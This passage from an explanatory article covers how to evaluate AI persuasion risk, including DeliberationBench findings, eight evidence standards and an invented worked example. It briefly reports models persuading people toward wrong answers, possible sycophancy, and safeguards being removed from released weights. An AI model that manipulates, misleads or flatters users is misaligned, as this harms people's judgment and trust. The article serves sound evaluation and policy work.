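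A model that refuses most requests to persuade people protects ordinary users better than it stops a determined campaign. If it refuses four times out of five, at random, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one attempt, and can reuse the instructions that worked. To judge the danger, researchers need to know how often a model can be made to attempt persuasion and how much people's judgments change when it does.

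### Comparing AI with public deliberation

Answers to policy questions can't be marked wrong, so researchers need another way to tell good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls, a method political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. People may accept this as a fair way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

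The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot design from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate the proposals on one topic, chat with one of six models, and rate the proposals again. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic they had rated, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. In the policy discussions, they told the models only not to reveal their name or maker.

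People who discussed the topic changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. On a 100-point scale, 0.94 equals 9.4 points, the same as the average effect in the UK political experiments. But the UK figure is movement in the AI's direction beyond that of a control group, while the 0.94 includes movement in either direction, even random changes. If nobody had been persuaded and each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.83, the average change would also have been about 0.94.

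The main finding is that proposals that had gained support on average after public deliberation also tended to do so after conversations with AI. This held for the political proposals (p = .02) and for those about chatbots (p = .01). The association was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = .46 and p = .26).

This is some evidence that the conversations influenced people partly through the same information and arguments that citizens meet in a deliberative poll. A model pushing a private agenda would be unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance. However, the control group was only a third as large as the other group, so an association was harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing.

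Researchers also have to compare the size and direction of the change for each proposal, because a positive correlation between the effects of AI and deliberation doesn't show that AI moved opinion by the right amount, or even in the right direction. Suppose deliberation changes the average ratings of three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and conversations with an AI change them by +1.1, +0.6 and +0.1. The correlation is perfect, but the AI slightly raised support for a proposal that deliberation made less popular.

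AI and deliberation clearly differed in their effect on the partisan gap. The deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 on the 10-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same (+0.03). The researchers suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. People in a deliberative poll also have to listen to citizens who disagree with them, which a private chat doesn't require.

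The six models influenced opinion in much the same way, although participants liked some far better than others. That is only mildly reassuring, because models trained on similar text could share the same bias.

People can also dispute the use of deliberation as a yardstick. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. Members of a small group may go along with its most confident speaker. The polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. They acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are from the US.

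An AI might do better than a deliberative poll, for example by correcting a mistake in the briefing, so a difference between their results is a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm. The researchers are especially worried by differences that would benefit the model's maker. Several of the proposals could reveal such a difference, including one on whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations without telling them.

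*DeliberationBench* tests models with ordinary settings, so it measures the influence they have when nobody is trying to misuse them. A model whose influence closely matches that of deliberation could still be very good at promoting a false claim when told to.

### Eight standards

A claim that a model is dangerously persuasive should meet eight standards. A claim that it is safe should meet them too.

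1. The researchers should state the outcome scale. "12 points" could refer to a probability, an attitude rating or the share of people who choose an answer. Even among probabilities, a 12-point rise from 2% is a much larger change in the odds than one from 50%. If the worry is about what people will do, researchers should measure actions as well, since the AI that changed attitudes most in the petition experiments did not get the most signatures.

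2. There should be a control group, because answers change without persuasion. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the rise in risk estimates after the Harvard talk came from the arguments.

3. The study should compare the AI with strong human rivals. This shows what AI adds to the persuasion that money can already buy. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over coached debaters was only half its lead over randomly chosen people. A model that merely ties with a debater can still be dangerous, though, because there are few good debaters and each can hold only one conversation at a time.

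4. Researchers should have the AI argue for both true and false claims. A good teacher would also score highly if every claim in the test were true. In the paid quiz, Claude moved people about as far toward wrong answers as toward right ones, which is much more worrying. Where there is no right answer, researchers can test both sides of the question, check the AI's factual claims and compare the result with public deliberation.

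5. There should be a follow-up. About 40% of the effect on political attitudes in the UK was left after a month, while the drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two. How long to wait depends on the decision at stake. An effect on voters matters only if it lasts until they vote, but someone who moves their savings during the conversation can lose them even if they think better of it the next day.

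6. The report should show the whole distribution of changes. An average can hide a few very large moves, as it did in the experiment with photographs of faces. A small group that moves very far may matter most, especially if it includes the decision-makers in the EU's definition. Researchers should show the control group's distribution as well, because careless answers also produce large changes.

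7. The estimate of harm should use realistic exposure. Researchers pay participants to talk, but very few people accept an unpaid invitation. The population formula used for the advertising campaign therefore gives a better idea of the harm than the shift in a survey does.

8. A null result should come with a bound on the effects it excludes. People in the forecasting experiment did about equally well with a sound assistant and a flawed one, but with only six questions, a sizable difference remained possible.

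The eighth standard determines how large a safety test has to be. Suppose a model has no effect and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point effect, researchers need about 250 people in each of two groups. Ruling out a 2-point effect takes about 1,600 per group, and ruling out a half-point effect takes about 25,000. A company can't know whether its test was large enough unless it specifies what size of effect it considers dangerous.

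A null result also applies only to the version of the model that researchers tested. GPT-5.2 lowered belief in conspiracy theories even when told to promote them, but that is weak evidence of how persuasive it would be without its safeguards. Additional training can also make a model more persuasive, as it did for a small open model in the UK experiments. The EU code addresses this problem by requiring companies to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, quoted by Fortune, criticized OpenAI's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of models with such training.

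### One claim put through the list

A hypothetical headline reads "Model X moves beliefs by 12 points". The study behind it recruited 1,600 people online and had half of them talk with the model for ten minutes. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Standard | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Outcome scale | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 |
| Control group | Rose by 3 points after a chat about travel |
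| Human rivals | Coached canvassers achieved 7 points more than the control group |
| True and false claims | On factual questions, 10 points toward right answers and 9 toward wrong ones |
| Follow-up | 4 points more than the control group after a month |
| Distribution | 10% moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 2% of the control group |
| Exposure | 2% of people invited outside the study had a conversation |
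| Null result | No significant effect among people over 70 |

The headline's "beliefs" is misleading because the study measured attitudes. The model's effect is 9 points rather than 12, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 11 if individual changes have a standard deviation of 20. The model beat the canvassers by 2 points. If a campaign invited the public to chat with the model and the effect faded at the same rate, average support among everyone invited would be about 0.08 points higher a month later.

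Two rows of the table are still worrying. Model X is almost as good at promoting wrong answers as right ones, so whoever controls its instructions can use it to mislead people. Also, one person in ten moved at least 40 points, which contributes at least 4 points to the original 12-point average. Researchers should find out who these people are and whether they would act on their new opinions.

The null result for people over 70 is not reassuring. If there were 80 of them in each group and the estimated effect was 3 points, the confidence interval would run from about −3 to 9 points. The model may have no effect on older people, or it may influence them as much as everyone else.

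Model X would not clearly meet Google DeepMind's threshold, because the study shows neither a high-stakes decision nor severe harm. Under the EU code, the answer would depend on the levels the model's maker had chosen. The evidence justifies more tests, particularly with health or financial decisions, but does not show that the model could swing an election.

### Missing a danger and raising a false alarm

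Regulators who wait for evidence that meets all eight standards will act too late. Companies may replace a model before a months-long follow-up produces results. Researchers also can't ethically collect some of the most important evidence, such as how long a harmful false belief lasts without a correction. Waiting for visible effects on an election wouldn't help either, because polls are too imprecise to detect small effects.

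Raising an alarm whenever a short survey finds a shift in attitudes has drawbacks too. Nearly every capable model moves attitudes by several points in a ten-minute chat, so this test would flag most of them. Strict limits on persuasion would block useful conversations, including the kind that has lowered belief in conspiracy theories. And if people come to think that chatbots can make anyone believe anything, they may dismiss accurate answers or refuse to accept an election result.

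Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A short survey flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 30% of the others, producing 45 correct alarms and 285 false ones. Only about 14% of its alarms are correct. A much stricter test flags half of the dangerous models and 1% of the others. About 70% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 25 dangerous models.

The right test depends on what people would do if it indicated danger. A 14% chance of danger justifies any precaution whose downsides are less than about a seventh of the harm it would prevent. A larger trial, closer monitoring of conversations, or telling users what a chatbot is trying to do would often meet that condition. In a UK experiment, telling users this cut the shift in attitudes by about half. Keeping a useful model from the public would usually require stronger evidence.

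Regulators could therefore respond in stages. A controlled study that finds a large immediate effect, especially for false claims, should be enough to justify requiring more testing and some inexpensive safeguards. Before restricting a model, regulators should usually also have evidence about lasting effects and realistic exposure. Google DeepMind's framework already has two such stages, since a model can trigger an alert before it reaches the threshold. But the manipulation alert would be more useful if the company published the effect size that triggers it.

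How much evidence to require also depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can change the instructions or withdraw the model when a later study finds a problem. Once it has published the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so the more expensive tests have to come before the release.
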